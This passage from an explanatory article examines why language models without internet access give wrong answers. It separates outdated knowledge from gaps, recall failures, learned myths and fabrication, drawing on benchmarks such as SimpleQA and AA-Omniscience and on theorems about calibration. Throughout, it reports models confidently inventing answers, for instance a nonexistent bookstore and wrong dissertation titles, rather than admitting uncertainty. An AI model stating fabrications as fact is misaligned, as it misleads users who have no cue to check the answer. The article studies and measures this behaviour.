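# Do language models still make things up without internet access? Outdated knowledge, missing knowledge and fabrication as causes of wrong answers

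## What a model can draw on without the internet, and the kinds of wrong answer

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a large collection of books, websites and other documents, after which it can answer questions on almost any subject, though sometimes wrongly. The wrong answers often sound as fluent and confident as the right ones, and researchers call this hallucination. Many chatbots now search the web before they answer. Without that search, a model has only what it retained from training, so when it gets something wrong, it is natural to suspect that its information is out of date.

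Models without internet access sometimes give wrong answers because their knowledge is outdated or missing, but they also make things up and get facts wrong that they hold. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) put short factual questions to two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, with no source to look up the answers. They also reworded the questions and changed the settings. The models correctly answered 62 per cent of the questions they had first got wrong on at least one of these other attempts. A few of those correct answers may be lucky guesses, and both models are small by 2026 standards. Still, if a model already held the right answer, the lack of an update cannot explain its error.

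### How a closed-book answer comes about

Closed-book answering means answering from the model's weights alone, with no search, documents or other tools. The weights are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. During training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Repeated over a large amount of text, this leaves traces of facts in the weights. For example, "Lisbon" becomes very probable after "the capital of Portugal is". This is a kind of lossy compression. The model can reproduce some frequent passages almost word for word, but it keeps much of the rest only as a tendency to favor some continuations over others, and a good deal is lost.

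To answer a question, the model computes probabilities for the first token of the answer, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. Written out, the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is a product over its tokens, each conditional on the question and on the tokens before it:

$P(y \mid x) = \prod_t P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$

That formula has no term for truth. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, point out that the usual training objective does not explicitly penalise factual inconsistencies, and that a wrong token early in an answer can lead to more wrong ones, because the model continues from its own text. Many systems also pick tokens partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. The model never consults a database or checks the finished sentence against a source. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk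 Management Framework* (2024), a guide from the US government's standards institute, describes confident false output as a natural result of the design, because the same next-token prediction produces both accurate and inaccurate text.

Every model has a training cutoff, the date after which its training data contain little or nothing, though its knowledge of a given subject may stop earlier. Without internet access, a model can't look up anything newer than the cutoff or anything older that training failed to preserve, but it keeps everything stored in its weights. A model running on a laptop has the same capitals, plots of novels and popular myths in its weights offline as it does online. Facts that were true in 2021 also remain in the weights alongside current ones, with no reliable marker of which are out of date.

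### Five kinds of error

According to the survey *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (2025), a model answering without looking anything up is limited by how much of the world's factual knowledge its training data cover and by how well it learns and retrieves what they contain. Either limit can lead to wrong answers, as can training data that were false from the start or have since become false.

*Stale recall* is giving an answer that was once true but no longer is. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a test of hallucination, gives the example of a model whose training data end in September 2023. After the 2024 Paris Games, someone asks it when the latest Summer Olympics took place. The model gives Tokyo, 23 July to 8 August 2021, which would have been right a year earlier.

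*Missing knowledge* means that a fact was absent from the training data, or that it was present but the model didn't learn it. For example, the opening hours of a village bakery may not appear in the data at all. A minor official's birthday may appear only once, and Alansari and Luqman report that models do markedly worse on people and things that rarely appear in their training data.

*Failed recall* occurs when the weights hold a fact but the question as worded does not bring it out, though another wording does. For example, a model may name Charles Dickens as the author of *Pride and Prejudice*, then name Jane Austen when the user rephrases the question. Kim and colleagues call such an error a "semantic illusion", after an old trick question put to people. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", though they know that the ark was Noah's.

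A *learned falsehood* is a statement that was never true but that the model repeats from its training data. Alansari and Luqman give the example of the light bulb, whose invention many popular histories credit to Thomas Edison alone. A model trained on those histories is liable to do the same.

*Fabrication* is asserting a specific answer with no stored fact behind it. In an example from *HalluLens*, a user asks about a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse, which does not exist, and the model describes its unique collection of novels. Real cases can be harder to classify. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) asked Llama 2 Chat 70B several times for the function of STARD10, a protein that transfers lipids (fats) between membranes. Its different answers were that the protein inhibits a growth pathway, shapes the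 cell's skeleton, plays a role in forming egg and sperm cells, or regulates lipid metabolism. The last is closer to the truth, but the answers alone don't show whether the model was inventing throughout or had some faint trace of the fact.

### Why these are not rival explanations

The five kinds of wrong answer can't be measured as shares of a total, because they describe different sorts of thing. Staleness is a relation between a stored fact and the world. The Tokyo answer went stale when the Paris Games opened, though the model's weights did not change that day. A gap is a state of the model, and it exists whether or not anyone asks about it. Fabrication is something the model does when it is asked a question, often in response to a gap.

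The same missing fact can therefore lead to quite different answers. If a model's training data stop shortly before the announcement of the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature and a user asks who won in 2023, the model may abstain by replying that it doesn't know. Or it may name Haruki Murakami, a wrong answer that *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) uses as an illustration (Jon Fosse won). This is a fabrication because the weights contain nothing about the result. If the user asks for the *latest* laureate instead, the model may well give the 2022 winner, which is stale recall. A count of errors due to missing knowledge and a count of fabrications would both include the Murakami answer, so the two counts can't simply be added together.

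Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that an instruction can change how often models express doubt when they are wrong, without changing what they know. In the first scheme, every instruction only told the models to answer. Of the questions that a model first got wrong, 36 per cent stayed wrong under every wording and setting with no expression of doubt, and 2 per cent stayed wrong but drew at least one expression of doubt. The researchers then added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know" if uncertain. The share with no expression of doubt fell to 4 per cent, and the share with at least one rose to 32 per cent. The new instruction supplied no facts, so any gaps in the models' knowledge remained.

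That result is slightly less dramatic than it looks, because a question moved into the doubtful group if the model expressed doubt in even one attempt. The model could still assert the wrong answer in all the others.

Whether a wrong answer is classed as missing knowledge or failed recall also depends on how many wordings of the question are tried. A model that answers ten rewordings incorrectly may answer the eleventh correctly, so further attempts can only lower the number of questions it has never answered correctly. Kim and colleagues therefore treat their count of persistently wrong answers as an upper limit on the knowledge that questioning cannot reach.

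### What counts as a hallucination

Liu and colleagues trace the term "hallucination" to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. People working on automatic summaries then used it for any statement that the original document did not support, even a true one. Once models began answering questions without a source document, the term came to cover factual errors in general.

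Liu and colleagues propose to address this by making the standard of comparison explicit. An evaluator first chooses a reference world (a document, a database, the real world today) and a rule for what to do when sources conflict. The output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. Suppose a prompt contains the sentence "Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street," and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no address. Someone testing summaries would mark the reply as a hallucination because it contradicts the text, but someone testing general knowledge would not.

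Whether an outdated answer counts as a hallucination depends on whether it is checked against the world or the training data. Tokyo is wrong by today's facts but correct by training data that end in 2023. Bang and colleagues use the training data as their standard and classify outdated answers as factuality errors, not hallucinations. They have a good practical reason, since abstaining prevents hallucinations but does not give an outdated model the new information it needs. But their definition also exempts any statement that some part of the training data supports, so, awkwardly, the claim about Edison and the light bulb would not count as a hallucination. The definition is also hard to apply from outside, because evaluators often cannot inspect a model's training data. *HalluLens* works around this by assuming that most advanced models have trained on Wikipedia, and by asking about things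 that do not exist.

Alansari and Luqman take the broader view and list outdated knowledge as a source of hallucination, along with learned falsehoods and rare facts. An earlier survey by Zhang and colleagues, as summarised in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026), also groups outdated knowledge with factual gaps and reasoning failures. Bang and colleagues criticise Zhang's survey for confusing hallucination with factuality. The broad usage is more natural for the person who has just been told Tokyo, since the answer is wrong and nothing in it shows that. But it produces a single hallucination rate that combines errors newer data would fix with errors it wouldn't.

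Other researchers use confidence to decide what counts as a hallucination. The human graders for *HalluScore* (2026), a question-answering test, record a hesitant wrong answer as an error and reserve "hallucination" for unsupported claims that the model presents as fact. Kim and colleagues argue for the same restriction because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it, though only 35 per cent of the hallucination papers they audited define the term that way. From here on, "hallucination" means a wrong answer stated without any sign of doubt, whatever its cause. The Tokyo and Storyhouse answers both count as hallucinations under this definition, but it doesn't explain where each came from.

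More detailed classifications do not necessarily help with that question. *HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sorts hallucinations into eleven types and separates errors of factual recall from invented entities and invented claims about real ones. But it distinguishes contradiction from fabrication by whether established knowledge can directly refute the statement. Prize records refute the Murakami answer, so it would probably be classed as a recall error even if the model had never learned the relevant fact.

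### Three meanings of "confabulation"

Some authors prefer "confabulation", a clinical term for the false stories that patients with memory damage produce to fill the gaps, without intending to deceive. At least three conflicting definitions are in use, so the term is worse in practice than "hallucination", though it sounds more exact.

NIST uses "confabulation" for any erroneous or false content that a system presents with confidence. Farquhar and colleagues use it only for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly gives the G12C form of a protein called KRAS, and sometimes gives G12D under identical instructions. They explicitly exclude errors that a model repeats consistently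 because it learned them from bad data. Kim and colleagues define a confabulation as an answer that stays wrong under every rewording and setting, with no expression of doubt. The sotorasib error doesn't meet this definition because the model sometimes answers correctly. Yarin Gal of Oxford co-wrote both the Farquhar and Kim papers.

| Confident wrong answer | NIST | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
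|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo as the latest Games, on every attempt | Confabulation | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Edison as sole inventor of the light bulb, on every attempt | Confabulation | Not a confabulation | Confabulation |
| Wrong drug target on some attempts, right on others | Confabulation | Confabulation | Semantic illusion |
| A different wrong answer on every attempt, never the right one | Confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |

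Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, use the terms "randomness" and "prompt-agnostic errors" instead of "hallucination". They gave two versions of Llama 3 8B a multiple-choice question about treating a pregnant woman with suspected Lyme disease, and shuffled the order of the options. One version's answer changed with the order, while the other chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, every time. On an ordinary benchmark, where each question is put to the model once, the two versions would have scored the same.

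Repeating a question in this way is a good way to expose answers that the model picks more or less at random. It is much less useful for telling an outdated answer from a myth, because the model repeats both consistently. A consistent answer also doesn't prove that the model has stored a fact, because a model set to pick the most probable token every time will generally repeat an invented answer as consistently as a remembered one.

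## Offline tests on questions whose answers do not change

Asking questions whose answers do not change can separate outdated answers from myths, which repeating a question cannot do. Switching off search is not enough and, if anything, makes outdated answers more likely. The model that named Tokyo as the latest Olympic host, for example, could not look up the Paris Games.

Asking who was Britain's prime minister on 1 January 2010 avoids the problem. The answer will always be Gordon Brown, and it was public long before the training cutoff of any current model. Events after the cutoff therefore can't explain a wrong answer, though it could still be any of the other four kinds of error.

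To rule out outdated knowledge, a closed-book test needs a second control. Its questions must have fixed answers that were public before the training cutoff. Using old questions is not enough, because their answers can change. The tallest building in New York, for example, has changed many times over well more than a century.

### SimpleQA

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. The questions include who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno) and on what day Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* was certified gold (23 October 2018).

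The question writers had to word each question so that its answer would not change over time. "Who is Meredith's partner in *Grey's Anatomy*?" was not acceptable because a new season could change the answer, but adding "in Season 13" solved the problem. Writers were not allowed to just add "as of 2023" to a question. A second person then answered each question without seeing the first answer. The researchers dropped the question if the two answers disagreed or the second person thought the answer might change.

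Every question also had to be answerable by 31 December 2023. A model whose training data stop earlier in 2023 could therefore be asked about something it had no chance to learn. This is less likely with most of the paper's own examples, which range from a marriage in 1985 to a football match in 2022.

GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, answered 38.2 per cent of the questions correctly and 60.8 per cent wrongly, and declined to answer 1 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9 per cent correctly and 36.1 per cent wrongly, and declined the other 35 per cent. Both models are old now, but outdated information is unlikely to explain their wrong answers, because the answers to questions such as who received the 2010 Rosenblatt Award do not change.

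Wei and colleagues also asked models to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage, and the models consistently overstated it. The study's grading does not quite match the definition of hallucination used here, because it counts a wrong answer as incorrect even when the model hedges. If a model names the right footballer but adds that it thinks another man also scored, though it isn't totally sure, the answer is graded incorrect.

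### How AA-Omniscience works

AA-Omniscience is a larger test developed by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and still runs the test on new ones. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). An automated system built on GPT-5 draws the questions from authoritative publications, rewrites or discards ambiguous ones, and checks that the rest are hard enough by trying them on models from many developers.

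The test is closed-book. The instructions name the topic and ask for just the answer. They also tell the model that saying it doesn't know, or that it needs more context or tools, is better than giving a wrong answer, so the prompt gives it no reason to guess.

A second model compares each response with a reference answer and grades it correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. A response counts as not attempted if the model says it isn't certain without checking a source, or if it first admits ignorance and then suggests a couple of possible names. These rules make the "incorrect" grade closer to hallucination, in the sense used here, than SimpleQA's "incorrect" grade is.

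Let $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ be the numbers of correct, partially correct, incorrect and unattempted answers. The main score, the Omniscience Index, is

$\text{Index} = 100 \times \dfrac{c - i}{c + p + i + a}$

A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and the other two grades score zero. The index runs from −100 to 100. A guess with a 40 per cent chance of being right loses 0.2 points on average, since $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, while abstaining loses nothing. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refused every question would score 0 and would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested.

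The hallucination rate leaves the correct answers out altogether:

$\text{Hallucination rate} = \dfrac{i}{p + i + a}$

It is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. People easily misread it as the share of all answers that are wrong, which is usually much smaller. To get that share, multiply the hallucination rate by the proportion of questions that the model did not answer correctly:

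$\dfrac{i}{c + p + i + a} = \text{hallucination rate} \times (1 - \text{accuracy})$

In November 2025 only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so nearly all of them gave more wrong answers than right ones. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8. GPT-5 (high), which is GPT-5 set to reason at length before answering, tied for the highest accuracy at 39 per cent, but its hallucination rate was 81 per cent. This means that it gave wrong answers to 81 per cent of the questions it didn't get right. Those wrong answers made up about 49 per cent of all its responses, or roughly 2,960 out of 6,000, even though the instructions had invited it to say that it didn't know.

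### How many of those errors could be out of date

Jackson and colleagues estimated when the information needed for each question first became public, and found that fewer than 2 per cent of the questions (under 120) became answerable only in 2025. Even if GPT-5 (high) got all of these questions wrong, they would make up at most about 4 per cent of its roughly 2,960 wrong answers, and some of its errors on them would be fabrications, like the Murakami answer, rather than outdated answers.

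However, the 4 per cent covers only facts from 2025, so the total for outdated answers could be higher. If GPT-5's training data stop some months before the end of 2024, the model also lacked facts from late 2024, and the test was designed to favour recent information.

The bound also misses older questions whose answers have changed. For example, if a government set a tax threshold in 2015 and raised it in 2022, the new figure may be well within the training data, but so are seven years of web pages with the old one. A model that repeats the old figure is giving a stale answer. The test partly guards against this because its questions are supposed to include any context they need, such as a software version, and one revised question asks for a court case "decided in 2020". But Jackson and colleagues, unlike Wei and colleagues for SimpleQA, do not list among their requirements that answers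 must stay the same over time. An answer could also change after the question was written, and a model with newer data would then lose a point for giving the current answer.

For outdated knowledge to explain even half of GPT-5's errors, it would have to affect about 1,480 questions, a quarter of the test, and GPT-5 would have to get all of them wrong. That seems unlikely, because the test asks about things like a 1963 case in the Arkansas Supreme Court and the number of arteries that cross the rim of the pelvis.

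The limit is higher for models that make fewer mistakes. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model, had 16 per cent accuracy and a hallucination rate of 26 per cent. It gave wrong answers to about 22 per cent of the questions, so facts from 2025 could account for up to 9 per cent of its errors.

Llama 3.1 405B gives another reason to doubt that old data are the main problem. Meta released it in July 2024, so it can't have learned about anything later. Yet Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), reports that it had a hallucination rate of 51 per cent, one of the lowest in the test and far below that of GPT-5 (high), which came out more than a year later. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age.

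The test can't identify what caused the remaining errors. It puts each question to a model once, in one wording. Some of GPT-5's wrong answers probably concern facts that it would have recalled if asked differently, as often happened in Kim and colleagues' experiment, and some may repeat mistakes from its training data.

### Models that know about as much but err far more

The clearest comparisons are between models that get about the same number of questions right. The table shows results on the original 6,000 questions. The first four rows are from November 2025, and the hallucination rate for Claude 4.1 Opus comes from the launch announcement. For the later models, the accuracy figures come from *AA-Omniscience*, a results page that Artificial Analysis keeps updating. One edition gives the accuracy of GPT-5.5 (high), and another gives that of the two Google Gemini models. The news article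 *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports the hallucination rates of GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reports that of Gemini 3 Flash. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Model | Correct (% of all questions) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong (% of all questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 81 | 49 |
| Grok 4 | 39 | 64 | 39 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 48 | 31 |
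| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 26 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 56 | 86 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 55 | 50 | 22 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 54 | 91 | 42 |

The two Gemini models answer almost the same share of questions correctly, but Flash gives nearly twice as many wrong answers. Flash's 91 per cent is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, not among all its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a partial answer or none to about half of the questions it didn't get right. Newer information might raise Flash's accuracy, but the two models differ in what they do when they don't have the answer.

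Comparing GPT-5.5 (high) with GPT-5 supports the same point. GPT-5.5 has more knowledge, answering 56 per cent of questions correctly against GPT-5's 39, and so gives fewer wrong answers overall. But its hallucination rate is slightly higher, which means it is no more likely to decline to answer when it lacks the knowledge.

The pattern also appears on SimpleQA. Wizwand's *Fact-seeking Question Answering on SimpleQA no web*, a page on a site that collects published test results, lists results for two small OpenAI models with browsing disabled. o4-mini answered 24 per cent of the questions correctly and 75 per cent wrongly. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered slightly fewer correctly, 22 per cent, but only 26 per cent wrongly. These results suggest that OpenAI cut wrong answers by about two thirds without making the model more knowledgeable. Models differ greatly in how readily they abstain,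 largely because of how developers train and score them.

### The latest results

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with v1.1, which has 3,000 questions, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. It warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Most models score lower on v1.1 because the easy questions are gone. The 4 per cent limit on staleness doesn't carry over to v1.1, since the share of recent facts may be different.

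In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 per cent. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 per cent. All three models answered from their weights alone.

The most accurate model does not make the fewest mistakes. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68 per cent of the questions correctly and scored 46 on the index, which is now called the Net Score. If the score is still the percentage correct minus the percentage wrong, the model answered about 22 per cent of the questions wrongly. That is a hallucination rate of about 69 per cent, because 22 is 69 per cent of the 32 per cent it didn't get right. Gemini 4 Carbon has the best Net Score, 54. Combined with its hallucination rate of 11 per cent, that implies about 59 per cent correct and 5 per cent wrong. Carbon was about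 9 points less accurate than Fable 5.1, but it made less than a quarter as many errors.

Gemini 4 Argon is even more cautious. Its Net Score is not among the top three, so it can't have answered more than about 48 per cent of the questions correctly. It answered at most 4 per cent of all questions wrongly. A model without internet access will always have gaps in its knowledge, but Argon's results show that it doesn't have to fill most of them with invented answers, at least when the instructions allow it to abstain.

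A model can get a low hallucination rate by declining to answer almost every question, so the rate means little without the accuracy beside it. In one edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate on the older question set, at 1 per cent.

Developers also run closed-book tests and publish the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers 100Q-Hard, a set of difficult questions written by people. Without search or other tools, Mythos Preview answered 60.1 per cent correctly and was unsure about 12.9 per cent, leaving 27 per cent wrong. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, answered 41 per cent correctly. Because the test is internal, outsiders can't check how old the facts are or whether any of the answers have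 changed. The results support the view that strong models still make many closed-book errors, but they give little evidence about how many come from outdated knowledge.

### Faulty answer keys, automatic graders and hard questions

Some answers that a test counts as wrong are right. To find out how many, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 randomly chosen SimpleQA questions. The grader marked 56 of the answers wrong. The researchers checked these by hand and found that 15 were the grader's mistakes, 13 were mistakes by the person answering, and 28 resulted from problems with the questions. For instance, reputable sources disagree on when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve, and John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce appeared at the same exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

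That is an error rate of about 3 per cent. Subtracting 3 points from GPT-4o's 60.8 per cent still leaves nearly 58 per cent of its answers wrong. Jackson and colleagues give no comparable estimate for AA-Omniscience, but the corrections in v1.1 confirm that the original had some bad questions. Bad questions can't plausibly explain a 20-point gap between two Gemini models, but they account for a larger share of errors as models improve. If 3 per cent of the answer key were wrong in v1.1, that could explain up to a seventh of Claude Fable 5.1's errors, and perhaps most of Gemini 4 Argon's.

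Using one model to grade another is more problematic, because the grader may make mistakes too. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded SimpleQA answers and disagreed with only two of the grades, though this was not a formal study. Jackson and colleagues chose their grader, a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, because it agreed with human graders more closely than the alternatives they tried.

Their instructions to the grader are not entirely consistent. In one example, "100.2 million" is correct when the reference answer is "100 million", but in another, "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28. A software version given as "1.5" is incorrect when the reference is "1.5.0", although many programmers would accept it. Cases like these could shift a score slightly, but they don't explain errors such as a model placing a farm in Polk County when the court case concerned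 Faulkner County.

Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the grader again in August, from Gemini 3 Flash Preview to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, and said that most models' scores on its overall Intelligence Index moved by less than a point. That index averages AA-Omniscience with several other tests, so the hallucination results could have changed by more.

SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience both select hard questions, so a figure such as GPT-5's 49 per cent doesn't show how often a model is wrong about capital cities or cooking times, where the rate is surely much lower. SimpleQA's writers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. Wei and colleagues also tested Anthropic's models, partly to check that the questions weren't hard only for OpenAI's, and Anthropic's models did poorly too.

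Selecting difficult questions could also make outdated knowledge look like a more common cause of errors than it is in ordinary use. Models tend to fail questions whose answers changed recently or whose answer keys are wrong, so a filter that keeps the questions models fail will tend to keep these. SimpleQA has human checks against this, while AA-Omniscience relies more on its automated system. But this bias would make it harder to find that most errors have other causes. Even with such a filter, fewer than 2 in 100 of the original AA-Omniscience questions depended on facts from 2025.

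## Why complete and current training data would not prevent wrong answers

The tests on unchanging facts show that models make many mistakes that newer data would not fix. But real training data also contain gaps and errors, so these tests cannot show how a model would do with ideal data. To study that question, some researchers have worked out mathematically what to expect if the training data contained only true statements about an unchanging world. Others have built small artificial worlds in which they know every fact, and trained or tested models on them.

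Both approaches suggest that models would still make things up if their training data were true and current. It is harder to say what would happen if the data were also complete. The best-known theorem depends on facts missing from the data, so most of the evidence about facts in the data comes from experiments.

### A world without errors or news

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, start with a world much simpler than the real one, where nothing changes and every document is true and states at most one fact. The training data are a large random sample of these documents. The model then writes its own documents rather than answering questions.

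The theorem is about arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. One example in the paper is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch at Salumeria last Tuesday. By contrast, a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers and use it to tell that 572 is less than 120,523, even if it has never seen that statement. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for a model to get facts of this kind wrong.

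They accept that outdated and false training data also cause hallucinations. Their imaginary world has neither, so any remaining errors must have another cause.

### Why a calibrated model invents facts

The explanation starts with calibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days when she forecasts a 30 per cent chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability have, on average, the same probability of appearing in real text. Training encourages calibration by adjusting the model to match the probabilities of real text.

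Suppose half of all new posts about lunch describe a lunch that is not in the training data. A model that only repeated lunches from its training data would never invent one, but it would be badly calibrated, because it would give no probability to half of the new posts. A calibrated model has to give about half of its probability to lunches outside its training data, and nothing in that data shows which of them happened. For every real lunch there are a vast number of plausible ones that never took place, so nearly all of that half goes to false statements.

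Predicting how often a model will do this requires knowing how much the training data leave out. Kalai and Vempala use the Good–Turing estimate, a method from the 1950s that counts the items seen exactly once. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 30 of them are the only one of their species in the net, there is roughly a 30 per cent chance that the next butterfly will belong to a species not yet caught. Similarly, the share of training documents whose fact appears in no other document estimates the chance that the next document will contain a new fact.

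The once-seen facts are just a way to estimate how many facts the model has never seen. The model may still remember all the once-seen facts perfectly.

With a probability of at least 99 per cent over the choice of training data, the result is

$\text{hallucination rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - 300\,\dfrac{\text{number of facts}}{\text{number of possible falsehoods}} - \dfrac{7}{\sqrt{n}}$

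Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the once-seen share, $n$ is the number of training documents, and the hallucination rate is the share of the model's statements that are false, however confident they sound. The last two terms are usually tiny; with a million documents, $7/\sqrt{n}$ is 0.007. So if half of the lunch posts describe a lunch that appears only once, a calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it writes about.

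The result also assumes that, after training, every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. Real facts often have patterns that break this assumption. For example, some people eat the same lunch every day, and a model that learned their habits might fabricate less. Kalai and Vempala prove a weaker version of the result that allows for some of these patterns, but they acknowledge that the actual minimum rate of fabrication could be lower than their estimate.

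Collecting more data may not help much either. In many large collections, the share of items that appear only once stays fairly constant as the collection grows. A larger crawl of the web would therefore repeat some of the facts that had appeared only once, but also add new ones.

The theorem predicts that models will invent some kinds of facts more than others. In simulations by Miao and Kearns, changing the number of novel facts in the training data changed the hallucination rate as predicted, according to *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026). Models are also notorious for inventing books and articles, but the theorem doesn't explain this, since most real titles appear in many places. Kalai and Vempala suggest another cause, which is that models may lack the capacity to store every title along with everything else.

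### Writing true statements is at least as hard as recognising them

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". It connects the errors a model makes when writing with the errors it would make when sorting true statements from false ones.

The sorting test is a mixture of statements. Half are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are $|E|$ possible errors, the test counts a statement as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, and as an "error" otherwise. Kalai and colleagues show that

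$\text{err} \ge 2 \cdot \text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \dfrac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$

where err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of the test it gets wrong ("iiv" is short for "Is it valid?"), and $|V|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between how often the model's own output is above the threshold and how often the training text is.

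The factor of two comes from adding up two kinds of sorting mistakes:

- Let $f$ be the share of all possible errors that the model puts above the threshold. Each of them has a probability of more than $1/|E|$, so together they make up more than $f$ of what the model writes.
- Let $m$ be the share of the training text that falls below the threshold. If $\delta$ is small, about the same share of the model's output falls below it too. Valid statements can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this output, because there are only $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest is wrong.

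The model's error rate is therefore at least $f + m$, less the two corrections. Each kind of statement makes up half of the sorting test, so the model gets $(f + m)/2$ of the test wrong, which is why the bound has a factor of two.

The full theorem accounts for questions by replacing $|V|/|E|$ with the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. It applies to any base model (one trained only to predict text), whether or not the model writes one token at a time, provided that all the text it learns from is valid.

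The bound is only useful if $\delta$ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that it usually is after the first stage of training. If $\delta$ were large, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down would fit the training text better, and training tends to make such improvements. This is a good argument, but it doesn't guarantee that $\delta$ is small for every model. They also cite OpenAI's results for GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

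### The birthday example

Birthdays are a good example of arbitrary facts. Knowing one person's birthday says nothing about another's, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates. In the mathematical version, the training text answers each question about a birthday with either the correct date or "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 99 per cent,

$\text{err} \ge sr - \dfrac{2}{364} - \dfrac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$

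where $N$ is the number of training examples and $sr$, the singleton rate, is the number of people whose birthday appears exactly once, divided by $N$.

If the singleton rate is 20 per cent and there are 100 million examples, the second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5. A perfectly calibrated base model therefore gives a wrong date at least 18 per cent of the time. With only a million examples, the third term is much larger, and the minimum error rate falls to about 8 per cent. The simpler claim, that the error rate is at least 20 per cent if 20 per cent of birthdays appear once, is therefore an approximation for very large amounts of data.

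The 20 per cent is a share of training examples, although Kalai and colleagues call it a share of "birthday facts", which could easily be taken to mean a share of people. If 200 people's birthdays appear once each and another 800 people's appear ten times each, there are 8,200 examples and the singleton rate is 2.4 per cent, even though a fifth of the people are singletons. The error rate likewise weights each question by how often it comes up, so a question about Einstein counts for more than one about a stranger.

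A person's date of birth never changes, so none of these dates can become outdated. Newer training data might add missing birthdays, which would make the data more complete, but the existing dates would stay the same. The model fabricated its wrong dates because it lacked the right ones. They can't be outdated facts or learned errors, because they were never correct and were not in the training data.

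In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. He had completed it at Carnegie Mellon University in 2001, so the fact was more than 20 years old. GPT-4o, DeepSeek's R1 and a Llama 4 model each gave a different wrong title and a different wrong year, and two of them also named the wrong university. The theorem doesn't directly apply to these models because all three had received further training after the base stage.

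### How a model can escape the theorem

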